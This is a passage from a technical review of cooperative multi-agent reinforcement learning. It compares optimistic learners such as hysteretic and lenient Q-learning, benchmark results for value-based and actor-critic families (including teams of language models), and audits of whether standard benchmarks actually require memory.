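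Setting $\beta$ to zero gives an agent that never lowers an estimate. Distributed Q-learning, an older method by Lauer and Riedmiller, works this way, and provably finds the best joint policy if the environment is deterministic and every agent sees the state. When rewards are random, it remembers the luckiest outcome of each action. Matignon and colleagues tested this by making (B, B) pay 14 or 0 with equal probability, which leaves its average at 7 but makes its best outcome better than 11. In a third version, every joint action had a random reward. The share of trials that ended at the best joint action was:

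| | Fixed rewards | Only (B, B) random | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Recursive FMQ (frequency maximum Q-value) tracks each action's average reward, its highest reward and the frequency $F$ with which the highest reward occurs. It sets each action's value to $(1 - F)$ times the average plus $F$ times the highest. If both agents play B, the highest reward occurs half the time and B's value is 10.5. If both play A, the reward is always 11, so A's value is 11, slightly higher than B's. The method only works for one-step games.

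Omidshafiei and colleagues showed in target-capture tasks that hysteretic learning also works with deep networks that have memory. With three agents on a 4 × 4 grid, only 0.02% of joint states gave any reward. Ordinary recurrent Q-learners ended with returns near zero, while the hysteretic ones learned to coordinate. In a two-agent version, ratios of $\beta$ to $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.6 all worked, and 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. The agents overestimated their own returns throughout, but this did not matter here because they still ranked the actions correctly.

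### Optimism that wears off

Hysteretic agents stay equally optimistic for the whole of training. Lenient learning starts with more optimism and gives it up. Each state-action pair has a temperature $T$, which falls every time the agent visits it, and the agent ignores a negative update with probability

$$\ell(s, a) = 1 - e^{-K \, T(s, a)}$$

where $K$ sets how long the leniency lasts. With $K = 2$, an agent ignores 86% of bad surprises at a temperature of 1, and 18% at a temperature of 0.1. By the end it learns ordinary averages, so a lucky reward should no longer fool it. Wei and Luke's version for tables was in the top group more often than any of the methods they compared it with.

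Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues (2017) adapted leniency to deep Q-networks in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A network has no table of visits, so the algorithm groups similar images and keeps a temperature for each pair of group and action. It stores the leniency with each experience in the replay buffer.

In one test, two agents that both see the whole grid must pick up an object together and carry it to one of two zones. One zone always gives a reward of 0.8. The other gives 1 on 60% of deliveries and 0.4 on the rest, an average of 0.76. Over 40 runs, hysteretic agents learned to use the better zone in 42.5% of runs. A variant whose optimism shrank towards the end of each episode did so in 77.5%. Lenient agents reached 75% with ordinary $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, and 100% when the temperature also controlled exploration, with the best settings tried.

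That last figure needs some discounting because it comes from a search over settings on the same task. The best setting also took about 1.7 million more steps per run than another setting that reached 97.5%. In preliminary trials with prioritised replay, which samples some experiences more often than others, the lenient agents consistently chose the wrong zone. On a harder layout with narrow passages and fixed rewards, hysteretic learning with a well-chosen $\beta$ did as well as leniency in fewer steps.

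### Asking how surprising a bad result is

Lyu and Amato (2020), in *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the temperature with a measure that the agent computes from its own predictions. The network learns the whole distribution of returns for each action, in the form of quantiles, instead of only the mean. For each training sample, the algorithm computes the likelihood $L$ of the target's quantiles under the distribution the network currently predicts. The learning rate is then

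$$\mu = \begin{cases} \bar{\mu} & \text{if } \delta > 0 \\ \max(\beta, L) \, \bar{\mu} & \text{if } \delta \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the base rate. A bad result that the agent already expects gets nearly the full rate, while one that fits nothing it has learned gets the minimum, $\beta$.

In a task where agents must meet at a moving target, Lyu and Amato's method was more reliable than hysteretic recurrent Q-learning. With four agents, lenient Q-learning still failed in half the episodes, while their method stopped failing. With five, lenient Q-learning learned nothing useful, while their method did learn, though noisily. During the period of fastest improvement, $L$ was much higher for steps on which the agent itself had explored than for those on which only a team-mate had, although the agent had no labels distinguishing the two.

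Lyu and Amato conclude that the likelihood helps to separate a team-mate's exploration from randomness in the environment. It can do so only partly, because it measures how surprising a result is. A bad result that occurs at a steady rate becomes part of the predicted distribution, whether the cause is a slippery floor or a team-mate that explores on one step in ten. A rare accident, however, looks as surprising as a team-mate's mistake.

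They also tried leaving the values unbiased and making only the choice of action optimistic. The agent averages the upper part of each action's distribution and chooses the action with the highest average. In the Climb Game with a random partner, the top half of agent 1's outcomes averages 7.3 for A, 4.7 for B and 5.7 for C, so agent 1 would choose A. As exploration falls, the agent should widen the upper part until it is choosing by the ordinary mean. One of the two formulas in the paper, as printed, would narrow the upper part instead.

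*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats all these methods as one line of work, from hysteretic and lenient learning to recent versions of PPO that favour higher value estimates. PPO is an actor-critic method, so optimism is not limited to value-based training. The paper argues that most of these methods are ad hoc and lack a theory connecting them to established work on risk.

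### When the agent cannot see what went wrong

Relative overgeneralisation can occur without hidden information, but hidden information makes the methods for correcting it riskier. In the Climb Game with fixed rewards, an agent that plays A can work out its partner's action from the reward, because 11, −30 and 0 each result from a different partner action. When rewards are random or depend on something the agent cannot observe, the same reward can have several explanations.

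Suppose an action succeeds 90% of the time if the team-mate does its part, but always fails when the team-mate explores, which happens on 10% of steps. The action then fails 19% of the time, and about 53% of those failures are due to exploration. An agent can identify these failures if it sees where its team-mate went, but otherwise its guess about the cause of each failure is little better than a coin toss. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the action's correct value once the team has stopped exploring is 0.9. Averaging all outcomes gives 0.81, and ignoring every failure gives 1. The problem is worse in larger teams because someone is exploring more often. With four team-mates, at least one explores on 34% of steps.

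Matignon and colleagues' pursuit tasks suggest that partial observability can make optimistic learning fail. When two predators knew exactly where the prey and each other were, fully optimistic distributed Q-learning made about 25 captures per trial and hysteretic learning about 40, although the prey moved randomly. In a second task, four predators had to surround the prey, and each saw the others only as near or far in one of eight directions. The distributed Q-learners never learned to coordinate. Plain Q-learning did, after more than 5,000 trials, and then improved faster than hysteretic learning. Different positions looked the same to the agents, so the same action seemed to have random outcomes, and the optimistic learners treated the lucky outcomes as typical. The tasks also differ in team size and penalties, and each result averages only five runs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

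### Choosing between equally good joint actions

Miscoordination is a separate problem, which can arise even when agents don't undervalue any good action. Suppose two agents earn 10 if they both choose A or both choose B, and nothing if they differ. With a partner that chooses at random, each action is worth 5 on average, so the agents may pick different ones. Optimism doesn't help, because both actions have the same best outcome.

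Ordinary learning is often enough to solve this problem. If one agent happens to play A 55% of the time, A becomes worth 5.5 to its partner and B only 4.5, and this gap then grows. Claus and Boutilier's independent learners coordinated quickly in this game and reached each of the two solutions in about half of their trials. In a similar game with three actions and no penalties, all five methods that Matignon and colleagues tested reached an optimal joint action every time.

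When several joint actions are equally good, agents need a way to settle on the same one. In distributed Q-learning, each agent keeps its current choice until another action has a strictly higher value, so agents that once succeed together keep the actions that worked. Concurrent replay serves the same purpose by having agents learn from the same successes at the same time. Sharing one network makes agents with identical inputs choose the same action, which is useful if they should match but harmful if the best joint actions require them to differ.

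The two problems can also occur together. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game has two best joint actions worth 10, a safe one worth 2, and a penalty if each agent goes for a different one of the best two. If the penalty is −100 and the other agent plays at random, an agent's action in either of the best joint actions is worth −30 on average, while its safe action is worth about 0.7. The agents first have to learn to choose the better actions despite their low averages, and then agree on which of the two best joint actions to use.

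## How the two families compare in experiments

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) made an early, broad comparison of the two families in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. They trained nine algorithms on 25 tasks: six versions of Claus and Boutilier's two matrix games, four particle-world tasks, five StarCraft battles, seven foraging tasks and three warehouse tasks. The value-based algorithms were independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX. The actor-critic algorithms were MADDPG, COMA, IPPO, MAPPO, IA2C and MAA2C. IA2C and MAA2C are independent and centralised versions of advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy method that makes only one update on each batch and has no clipping.

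Neither family reliably solved the matrix games. In the penalty game, all nine algorithms settled on the safe joint action whenever the penalty was −25 or worse. In the Climb Game, the averages and spreads of the scores are consistent with independent Q-learning succeeding in two of five runs, VDN, QMIX and COMA in one each, and the other algorithms in none.

In the other environments, the ranking changed from task to task. These are some of the average returns over five runs:

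| Task | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX | MADDPG | COMA | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Listener | −18.4 | −16.0 | −11.6 | −13.6 | −30.4 | −13.1 | −10.7 |
| Predator-prey | 22.2 | 24.5 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 8.7 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| StarCraft, 3s_vs_5z | 21.2 | 19.0 | 16.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 19.4 | 18.2 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 grid, four agents, five items | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
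| Small warehouse, four robots | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 19.8 | 27.0 |

Independent Q-learning had the highest average on 3s_vs_5z, although VDN, IPPO and MAPPO were not significantly worse. It did badly in Speaker-Listener, where one agent has to tell the other which landmark to approach, and learned almost nothing in the warehouse. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute this to outdated experience in its replay buffer.

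That cannot be the whole explanation for the warehouse results. VDN and QMIX also failed, although they learn joint values, which are less affected by this problem. So did COMA, which has no replay buffer. All five algorithms that failed there learn action values, while the four that succeeded (IPPO, MAPPO, IA2C and MAA2C) learn only $V$. The robots receive a reward only when they complete a delivery, and Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that large networks over joint observations and actions need more frequent rewards. But that doesn't explain why independent Q-learning failed, since it has no such network.

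The on-policy algorithms also trained for ten times as many steps as the off-policy ones, 40 million against 4 million in the warehouse. The extra data may have helped the PPO and A2C methods, but it was not enough for success on its own, since COMA also had it and failed.

COMA and MADDPG were among the weakest algorithms in most tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues found that COMA's counterfactual advantages had very high variance, and they suspect that the Gumbel-softmax contributed to MADDPG's poor results.

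### The same number of steps for everyone

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave all their algorithms the same number of training steps on each task. They tested 11 algorithms on harder versions of the foraging, warehouse and navigation tasks, and added cooperative video games and puzzles. QMIX failed in many of the tasks with rare rewards, but did very well in others:

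| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 12 × 12 grid, two agents | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Foraging, 30 × 30 grid, seven agents | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Tiny warehouse, four robots, hard version | 0.0 | 11.7 | 6.9 | 17.1 |
| Cooperative navigation, four agents | −1,278 | −767 | −1,190 | −971 |
| Cooperative navigation, eight agents | −6,414 | −13,260 | −5,962 | −5,926 |
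| Overcooked, cramped room | 0 | 87 | 287 | 280 |
| Cooperative Pong | 199.6 | 197.8 | −0.3 | 13.2 |

In Cooperative Pong, two agents keep a ball in play, and each sees only its own half of the screen. The value-based methods QMIX and QPLEX far outscored the actor-critic methods MAPPO and MAA2C, but an actor-critic method with a transformer network scored 200, so neither family was consistently better in this game.

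Value decomposition did worse as teams grew. QPLEX was the best of all 11 algorithms in navigation with four agents and one of the two worst with eight. In foraging, however, the larger teams also had larger grids to search, so the number of agents may not have caused the failures.

Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that value decomposition needs fairly frequent rewards. QPLEX's results in the hard warehouse are a counter-example, though they varied greatly between runs. CDS, which adds an exploration bonus to QPLEX, reached 27.4 there, about the same as the best actor-critic method's 27.9. This suggests that finding the rewards was at least part of the difficulty.

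The algorithms took different amounts of computing time to train for the same number of steps. On a foraging task, QMIX took 8 hours on average and MAPPO took 2. In the warehouse, QMIX took 46 hours and MAPPO took 12. QMIX was faster in the video games with image observations, taking 40 hours compared with 82 for MAPPO. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used default settings or those from the original papers, so some of the failures might disappear with tuning, although their preliminary tests found no significant differences.

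### Adding one difficulty at a time

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) started with a simple task and made it harder in stages to find which feature makes an algorithm fail. Comparing results from a foraging task and a video game can't show this, because the two differ in too many ways.

Each agent is a radio link between two vehicles on a simulated highway. At every step it chooses one of four channels and one of four power levels, the lowest of which is effectively off. Agents on the same channel interfere with each other and with the links between vehicles and a base station. The shared reward is the sum of the data rates, plus a bonus in the longer tasks for delivering messages early.

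Wang and colleagues compared four value-based methods (independent Q-learning, hysteretic Q-learning, VDN and QMIX) with four actor-critic methods (IA2C, MAA2C, IPPO and MAPPO), using five runs each. A score of 0 matches a random policy. A score of 1 matches the best joint action in the one-step task and a strong search-based policy in the other tasks, where scores can therefore exceed 1.

The one-step task has four agents in fixed positions and no hidden information, so it mainly tests whether agents can coordinate while they all learn. VDN and QMIX found the best joint action in 91% of runs, independent and hysteretic Q-learning in 68%, and the actor-critic methods in about half. Centralised critics did not help, which is what Lyu and colleagues' theorem would suggest. The mistakes lowered scores only slightly, and every method averaged at least 0.98. Nearly all the learned joint actions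 were equilibria. The worst equilibria scored as low as 0.73, but the suboptimal ones the agents reached were on average only 0.03 below the best.

Extending the task to 50 steps made almost no difference. The next stages added random fading of the radio signals, then larger teams. Up to that point, a separate team trained for each arrangement of vehicles, but in the following stage one team had to learn a policy for 15,000 arrangements with four agents, or 60,000 with eight or 16. In the final stage, each agent saw only local information: the strength of its own channels, the interference it had just received, its message queue and the time.

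| Task | Agents | Value-based | A2C methods | PPO methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arrangement, with fading | 16 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.95 |
| Many arrangements, full state | 4 | 0.84–0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Many arrangements, full state | 8 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Many arrangements, full state | 16 | 0.33–0.38 | 0.58–0.59 | 0.84–0.85 |
| Many arrangements, local observations | 4 | 0.80–0.82 | 0.84–0.88 | 0.89–0.90 |
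| Many arrangements, local observations | 8 | 0.64–0.70 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Many arrangements, local observations | 16 | 0.52–0.60 | 0.79–0.84 | 0.84–0.87 |

With 16 agents and local observations, even the weakest actor-critic method did much better than the best value-based one. The average difference between the families was 28.5 percentage points with local observations and 36.3 points when every agent saw the whole state, so hidden information did not cause the gap. Simultaneous learning by 16 agents was not enough to cause it either, because the difference was only 8.5 points when the vehicles' arrangement was fixed.

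The large drop came from having to handle many arrangements with one policy. To check whether the policies were failing only on unfamiliar traffic, Wang and colleagues took nine arrangements from the training data and trained a separate team on each. Independent Q-learning averaged 0.80 with separate teams. Its single policy scored 0.35 on the same nine arrangements and 0.35 on nine new ones, so it had failed to learn even the arrangements it had trained on. IPPO scored 0.94 with separate teams, and its single policy scored 0.85 on both sets of arrangements.

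Hysteretic learning made little difference at any stage, which fits the finding that poor equilibria were not the main problem. In the tasks with many arrangements, value decomposition outperformed independent value-based learning by 1 to 7 points on average.

### When less information gives better results

With four agents, limiting each agent to local observations lowered every method's score by 0.04 to 0.08. With 16 agents, it raised the score of every method except IPPO, which lost 0.01. Local observations are much shorter than the full state, so the agents might have benefited from smaller inputs or from not receiving information about distant links.

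Wang and colleagues separated these explanations with a masking test. They kept the input at its full length but set everything outside the agent's local observation to zero:

| Input, with 16 agents | Independent Q-learning | VDN | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Full length, non-local parts set to zero | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Local observation | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

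Masking gave almost the same scores as the short input, so the lower scores were not due to input length. An agent with the full state could have ignored the extra information and done at least as well, but training did not produce such a policy. In Gözel's terms, the extra information increased the learning gap. The extra information harmed the two value-based methods far more than the PPO methods.

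Centralised critics helped only when the actors had local observations. In that case, MAA2C scored 0.04 to 0.05 higher than IA2C, and MAPPO scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher than IPPO, with the largest gap at 16 agents (0.87 to 0.84). When all the agents saw the full state, an independent critic had the same information as a centralised one, and scores in the tasks with many arrangements differed by no more than 0.01. Wang and colleagues consider IPPO a good compromise for large networks because it performs almost as well as MAPPO without a critic that processes every agent's data.

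### What else could explain the gap

In the tasks with many arrangements, the actor-critic methods trained for 10 million steps and the value-based methods for 1.5 million. Computing time was similar: the actor-critic methods took 13 to 26 processor-core hours per run with 16 agents and full state, and the value-based methods took 18 to 24. The comparison is reasonable if extra experience is easy to simulate, but it doesn't show which family would do better if both had the same amount of experience.

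The extra steps probably explain only part of the gap. In the masking test, IPPO and MAPPO trained for 5 million steps instead of 10 million and still scored 0.84 and 0.87 with local observations. Wang and colleagues also report that the PPO methods passed the value-based methods' best scores early in training.

Parameter sharing is a more serious problem for the comparison. In these tasks, the agents in each actor-critic team shared their networks, while each value-based agent had its own. With 16 agents, a shared actor learned from 160 million agent-steps of experience, about 107 times as many as the 1.5 million for a separate Q-network. With four agents, the ratio was about 27. The actor-critic methods' data advantage and their lead over the value-based methods therefore both grew with team size.

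Papoudakis and colleagues found that sharing parameters raised average returns everywhere except in the matrix games, so the value-based agents might have done considerably better with it. But sharing cannot account for every difference. In the task with a single arrangement and 16 agents, the A2C methods did not share parameters either, and they still scored slightly higher than the value-based methods. However, they trained for 5 million steps, while the value-based methods trained for 0.75 million.

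All the networks were feed-forward, so the policies with local observations were reactive, and the results may not apply to agents with memory. The study left out MADDPG because the actions were discrete. Wang and colleagues tuned every method on each category of task, so poor settings are a less likely explanation for the results than in the 2025 benchmark. However, all their tasks used the same highway and radio model.

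The value-based methods also used replay buffers and targets that bootstrap after a short lookahead, neither of which value-based learning requires. PQN-VDN uses neither, and Gallici and colleagues found it competitive with QMIX on SMAX and with MAPPO in Overcooked and Hanabi. Repeating the radio study with PQN-VDN and shared networks would be a much better test of whether learning action values is itself the weakness.

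### Battle simulators

StarCraft results may make QMIX look more generally useful than it is. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the rewards in SMAC and its successor SMACv2 are nearly monotonic, so QMIX's monotonicity restriction does little harm there. On SMACv2, a less restricted method achieved only slightly higher returns than QMIX and a similar win rate. Good results on these battles are therefore weak evidence of how well QMIX would perform on tasks in which an agent's best action depends strongly on what its team-mates do.

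Results on *TABX* (2026), another battle simulator, partly match those of the radio study. MAPPO and IPPO did well in most scenarios, and QMIX outperformed independent Q-learning in several. But IPPO outperformed MAPPO in three scenarios, so a centralised critic does not always help when agents have limited views.

The choice of StarCraft maps can also change the ranking. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the original StarCraft results, in which QMIX did better than VDN across 14 maps. When they picked just six of those maps, two from each level of difficulty, the two methods performed equally well and VDN needed less data. Published studies often use about six maps.

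Across 75 reviewed papers, reported win rates for QMIX on the same map differed widely. On MMM2, the differences remained even between papers that used the same game version and training length. A narrow win for one family on a few maps is therefore weak evidence that it is better, especially if the scores come from separate papers.

### Teams of language models

When the agents are language models, an action can be a whole written response. There are too many possible responses for a Q-network to output a value for each, so MADQN cannot be used in its usual form. The experiments here compare policy-gradient methods with and without a critic.

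Single language models are usually trained without a critic. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that the critic is typically another full-sized language model, which doubles the memory needed. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extended critic-free training to teams of models with a method called MAGRPO and used it for joint writing and coding.

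One way to reduce the noise in training without a critic is to sample several joint responses at every turn and continue the conversation from each. If $n$ agents sample $K$ responses at each of $\mathcal{H}$ turns, the number of responses they have to generate is

$$\frac{nK(K^{\mathcal{H}} - 1)}{K - 1}$$

For two agents, four samples and four turns, this requires 680 responses, compared with 8 for a single conversation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, calculate that the variance of the first-turn update would fall by a factor of 256. This assumes the 256 resulting conversations are independent, but they start from only four different opening moves, so the real reduction would be smaller.

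The same study compared MAGRPO with two actor-critic methods, one with a centralised critic and one with a separate critic for each agent. On short writing tasks with frequent rewards, all three did about equally well. On coding tasks with rare rewards and on longer tasks in the game Minecraft, the method with a centralised critic did best. MAGRPO needed many more samples, and the method with separate critics had difficulty converging. Liu and colleagues identify non-stationarity as a problem for separate critics.

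This benefit from centralisation is much larger than MAPPO's advantage over IPPO in the radio study. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason, but long text histories may be especially hard for a local critic to learn from.

Later work by an overlapping group changed what the actors and the critic receive. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, trained a small recurrent network to summarise each agent's information. During training, it learned to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's actions. The success rates on three of their six two-agent tasks were:

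| Task | Single agent with a critic | Two agents, centralised critic | Two agents, with belief summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 30.1% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Using phone tools | 55.8% | 59.2% | 77.5% |
| Editing files | 66.9% | 58.9% | 73.0% |

In the file-editing task, one agent could only read files and the other could only change them, so they had to spend time passing information. A single agent that could do both outperformed the ordinary two-agent team, but adding belief summaries put the team ahead. The summaries went to the actors as well as the critic, so the gain cannot be attributed to a better-informed critic alone. Chen and colleagues also did not test a method without a critic, and they tested bridge building on only three maps.

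## Whether the usual benchmarks require memory

A task can be partially observable without requiring memory. In Find Treasure, one agent stands on a switch that opens a door while the other goes through it. Lyu and colleagues point out that neither would gain from recalling earlier observations. Two agents that must meet on a grid without seeing each other don't need memory either, because both can go to the centre and wait. If most benchmarks are like this, the published comparisons are weak evidence about how well value-based and actor-critic methods handle partial observability.

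### StarCraft battles without observations

The original StarCraft benchmark, SMAC, starts each battle with the same units in nearly the same places. If nothing in a task is random, a team can succeed by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this works by training agents that received only their own identity and the current timestep. MAPPO's critic and QMIX's mixer still received the true state during training.

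On several maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, these "open-loop" MAPPO agents did as well as agents with full observations. On the maps where they did worse, Ellis and colleagues tried open-loop QMIX, which did well on some, including MMM2, a map used in earlier comparisons of MAPPO and QMIX. Neither method learned a good open-loop policy on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z or 5m_vs_6m.

A step counter can partly substitute for memory, so these agents were not strictly memoryless. But the result does show that many SMAC maps do not test whether agents can infer hidden information. Ellis and colleagues also predicted QMIX's joint values from the step number alone, with an error of 5 to 10% of the average value for most of an episode. This is weaker evidence, because the choice between two actions can depend on a smaller difference in value.

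SMACv2 randomises the units and their starting positions, and the open-loop method failed on every SMACv2 map. But randomness alone does not make hidden information matter. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent observes something that another needs to know and cannot infer from its own observation.

Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder variant, in which only the first agent to see an enemy is sure of seeing it later. For each of the other agents, a single random draw decides whether that enemy stays invisible for the rest of the episode. QMIX and MAPPO both did much worse when every draw hid the enemy than when none did, though QMIX's performance generally dropped less. Ellis and colleagues suggest that QMIX may make better use of the true state in training. But a smaller drop could also mean that QMIX did worse than MAPPO to begin with, when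 every agent could see the enemies. The test also varies what agents see rather than what they can remember.

### An audit of 37 tasks

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, directly tested whether memory helps. They trained IPPO and MAPPO with both recurrent and memoryless networks, using ten random seeds and tuning the settings for each task. They then paired runs with the same algorithm and seed, and subtracted the memoryless team's return from the recurrent team's. They used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences tended to be positive.

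A recurrent network can do better for reasons unrelated to remembering, so they also measured how much an agent's action depends on its history:

$$\frac{\text{MI}(h_i; a_i \mid o_i)}{\text{Ent}(a_i \mid o_i)}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about the action that remains given the current observation. The numerator, the conditional mutual information, is the part of that uncertainty that the history removes. The ratio is 0 if the history adds nothing and 1 if it removes all the remaining uncertainty. For recurrent agents, the network's internal state is used in place of the history. A task counts as benefiting from memory if recurrent agents earn significantly more reward than agents without memory and their ratio is higher than the average ratio after shuffling each agent's actions within episodes.

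A similar ratio covers private information. It estimates how much one agent's history and current observation help to predict a team-mate's action, beyond what the team-mate's own history and observation already predict. The number of tasks that passed each test was:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Memory helped | Private information helped to predict actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle worlds | 3 | 3 | 3 |
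| SMAX, original SMAC maps | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| MaBrax, robots with several agents controlling one body | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 tasks (43%). If it never helped, we would still expect about two positive results at a 5% significance threshold, so chance alone cannot explain 16.

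The other 21 results are harder to interpret because recurrent networks can also be harder to train. In one Overcooked layout, where agents see everything, the recurrent agents' median return was 220 lower. A similar drop could hide a real benefit from memory in other tasks. In Hanabi, where players have to work out their own cards from their partners' hints, Tessera and colleagues say that the recurrent agents failed to make meaningful use of their memory.

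The SMAX results do not necessarily contradict the open-loop victories in SMAC. A recurrent network can keep track of the timestep, so memory can help even where observations hardly matter. SMAX is also a separate simulator, and its battles may differ from SMAC's.

It is more surprising that memory did not help in *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), because its designers wanted hidden information to matter. The benchmark limits each agent's view and shows the recipe only to agents near an indicator. One reason memory did not help may be that agents can leave ingredients on a counter as a signal, which stays there for a memoryless agent to read. Gessler and colleagues saw agents signalling in this way.

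### What the information measures can show

All 37 tasks passed the test for history use, although fewer than half gained from memory. Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents often track past information that does not help them. The estimates may also be too high, because shuffling the actions breaks their link to the current observation as well as to the history. If the estimator does not fully account for the current observation, the observation's influence can be mistaken for that of history. Memoryless agents would be a useful check, since their true ratio is zero.

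The measure of private information has a true value of zero for every agent in the audit. A decentralised agent chooses its action from its own history alone, so once that history is known, a team-mate's history cannot help predict the action. The positive estimates must therefore be estimation errors. The measure still seems to respond to a task's design, since it was positive in one of the five fully observable Overcooked layouts and nine of the eleven in OvercookedV2. But it cannot show how much a team depends on private information, so the differences in return are better evidence.

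### Are the particle tasks almost fully observable?

The median gains from memory in the three particle tasks were:

| Task | What agents have to do | Gain from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Reference | Guide each other to landmarks by sending messages | 6.50 |
| Speaker-Listener | A speaker guides a listener to a landmark | 14.84 |
| Simple Spread | Cover separate landmarks without messages | 2.50 |

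The tasks' returns are on different scales, so the gains cannot be compared to find which task needs memory most. But the gains conflict with Lyu and colleagues' view that MADDPG's particle tasks are almost fully observable, which is why they expect state-based critics to do little harm there.

Both views could be right if good reactive policies exist but are hard to learn. In Speaker-Listener, the listener needs no memory once the speaker's code is fixed. But while the speaker is still exploring, some of its messages are wrong, and a listener that remembers several messages can give less weight to one that disagrees with the rest. In Gözel's terms, memory would then reduce the learning gap, even though the policy-class gap was already small.

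Unequal settings may also have affected the comparison. In the particle tasks, memoryless MAPPO collected data from 128 copies of the environment and recurrent MAPPO from 16. Over ten million steps, the memoryless version therefore learned from about 610 batches and the recurrent version from about 4,900. The memoryless batches were eight times as large, so it is unclear which version had the advantage. Both IPPO versions used 16 copies.

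### When conventions replace memory

Agents that train together can avoid the need for memory by making themselves predictable. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, demonstrate this with their Prediction Game. At every step, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what each of the others will choose. It sees only what its two neighbours did on the previous step, and the shared reward depends on how accurate the predictions are. Some agents were "blind", receiving no observations at all. The average scores over ten runs were:

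| | Recurrent | Memoryless | Blind recurrent | Blind memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two agents replaced | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did well because the team had learned regular patterns of action that its members could predict without observations. This is a legitimate solution to a Dec-POMDP, where the agents that train together also act together, but it makes the game a poor test of memory.

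The replacements followed fixed cycles, repeating one action for a few steps before moving to the next, and started each episode at a random point in the cycle. The other agents' scores fell by about half or more, whether or not they had memory. However, failure with new partners does not prove that agents cannot reason about others. In an example from Gessler and colleagues, one player sees a cat or a dog and presses a button that lights a numbered bulb. The number is always odd for one animal and even for the other. Independent Q-learners still failed with new partners because they had overfitted to the buttons their training partners used.

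Tessera and colleagues therefore trained new agents alongside the cycling partners from the start. The recurrent agents learned to predict their partners, the memoryless agents did worse, and the blind agents failed. So the same kind of network could use memory when the task had no easier solution.

### Whether value-based agents need memory more

The 2026 audit trained only IPPO and MAPPO, so it does not show how value-based agents use memory. It also left out the foraging and warehouse tasks, where earlier benchmarks had found large differences between the families.

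In theory, results may differ for value-based agents, because acting at random can partly make up for missing memory, as in Singh and colleagues' two-state problem. A PPO agent may therefore manage without memory in a task where a greedy Q-learner cannot.

Planning algorithms can estimate what memory is worth without training either kind of agent. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, computed policies from known models of several tasks, allowing each agent between one and four memory states. With one state, an agent knows only its current observation and the step number. The returns over 20 steps were:

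| Task | One memory state | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | −31.77 | 27.63 | 31.58 | 30.69 |
| Cooperative Box Pushing | 448.09 | 469.39 | 472.97 | 474.25 |
| Mars Rovers | 50.47 | 52.36 | 50.59 | not tested |

A single bit of memory greatly improves the result in Dec-Tiger, while four memory states add only about 6% in Box Pushing. Memory makes little difference in Mars Rovers, where the agents visit sites to collect data. Dec-Tiger is by far the smallest of the three problems, so size is a poor guide to whether a task needs memory. The planner finds only local optima, which is why three memory states could score higher than four in Dec-Tiger. Sinha and colleagues call for new benchmarks that both require memory and have large state spaces.

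### What a fair test would contain

An experiment comparing how much value-based and actor-critic methods depend on memory has to train both with and without it. Suppose memory raised a value-based method's score from 40 to 70 and an actor-critic method's from 60 to 70. The recurrent versions would tie, so comparing only those would miss the value-based method's greater dependence on memory.

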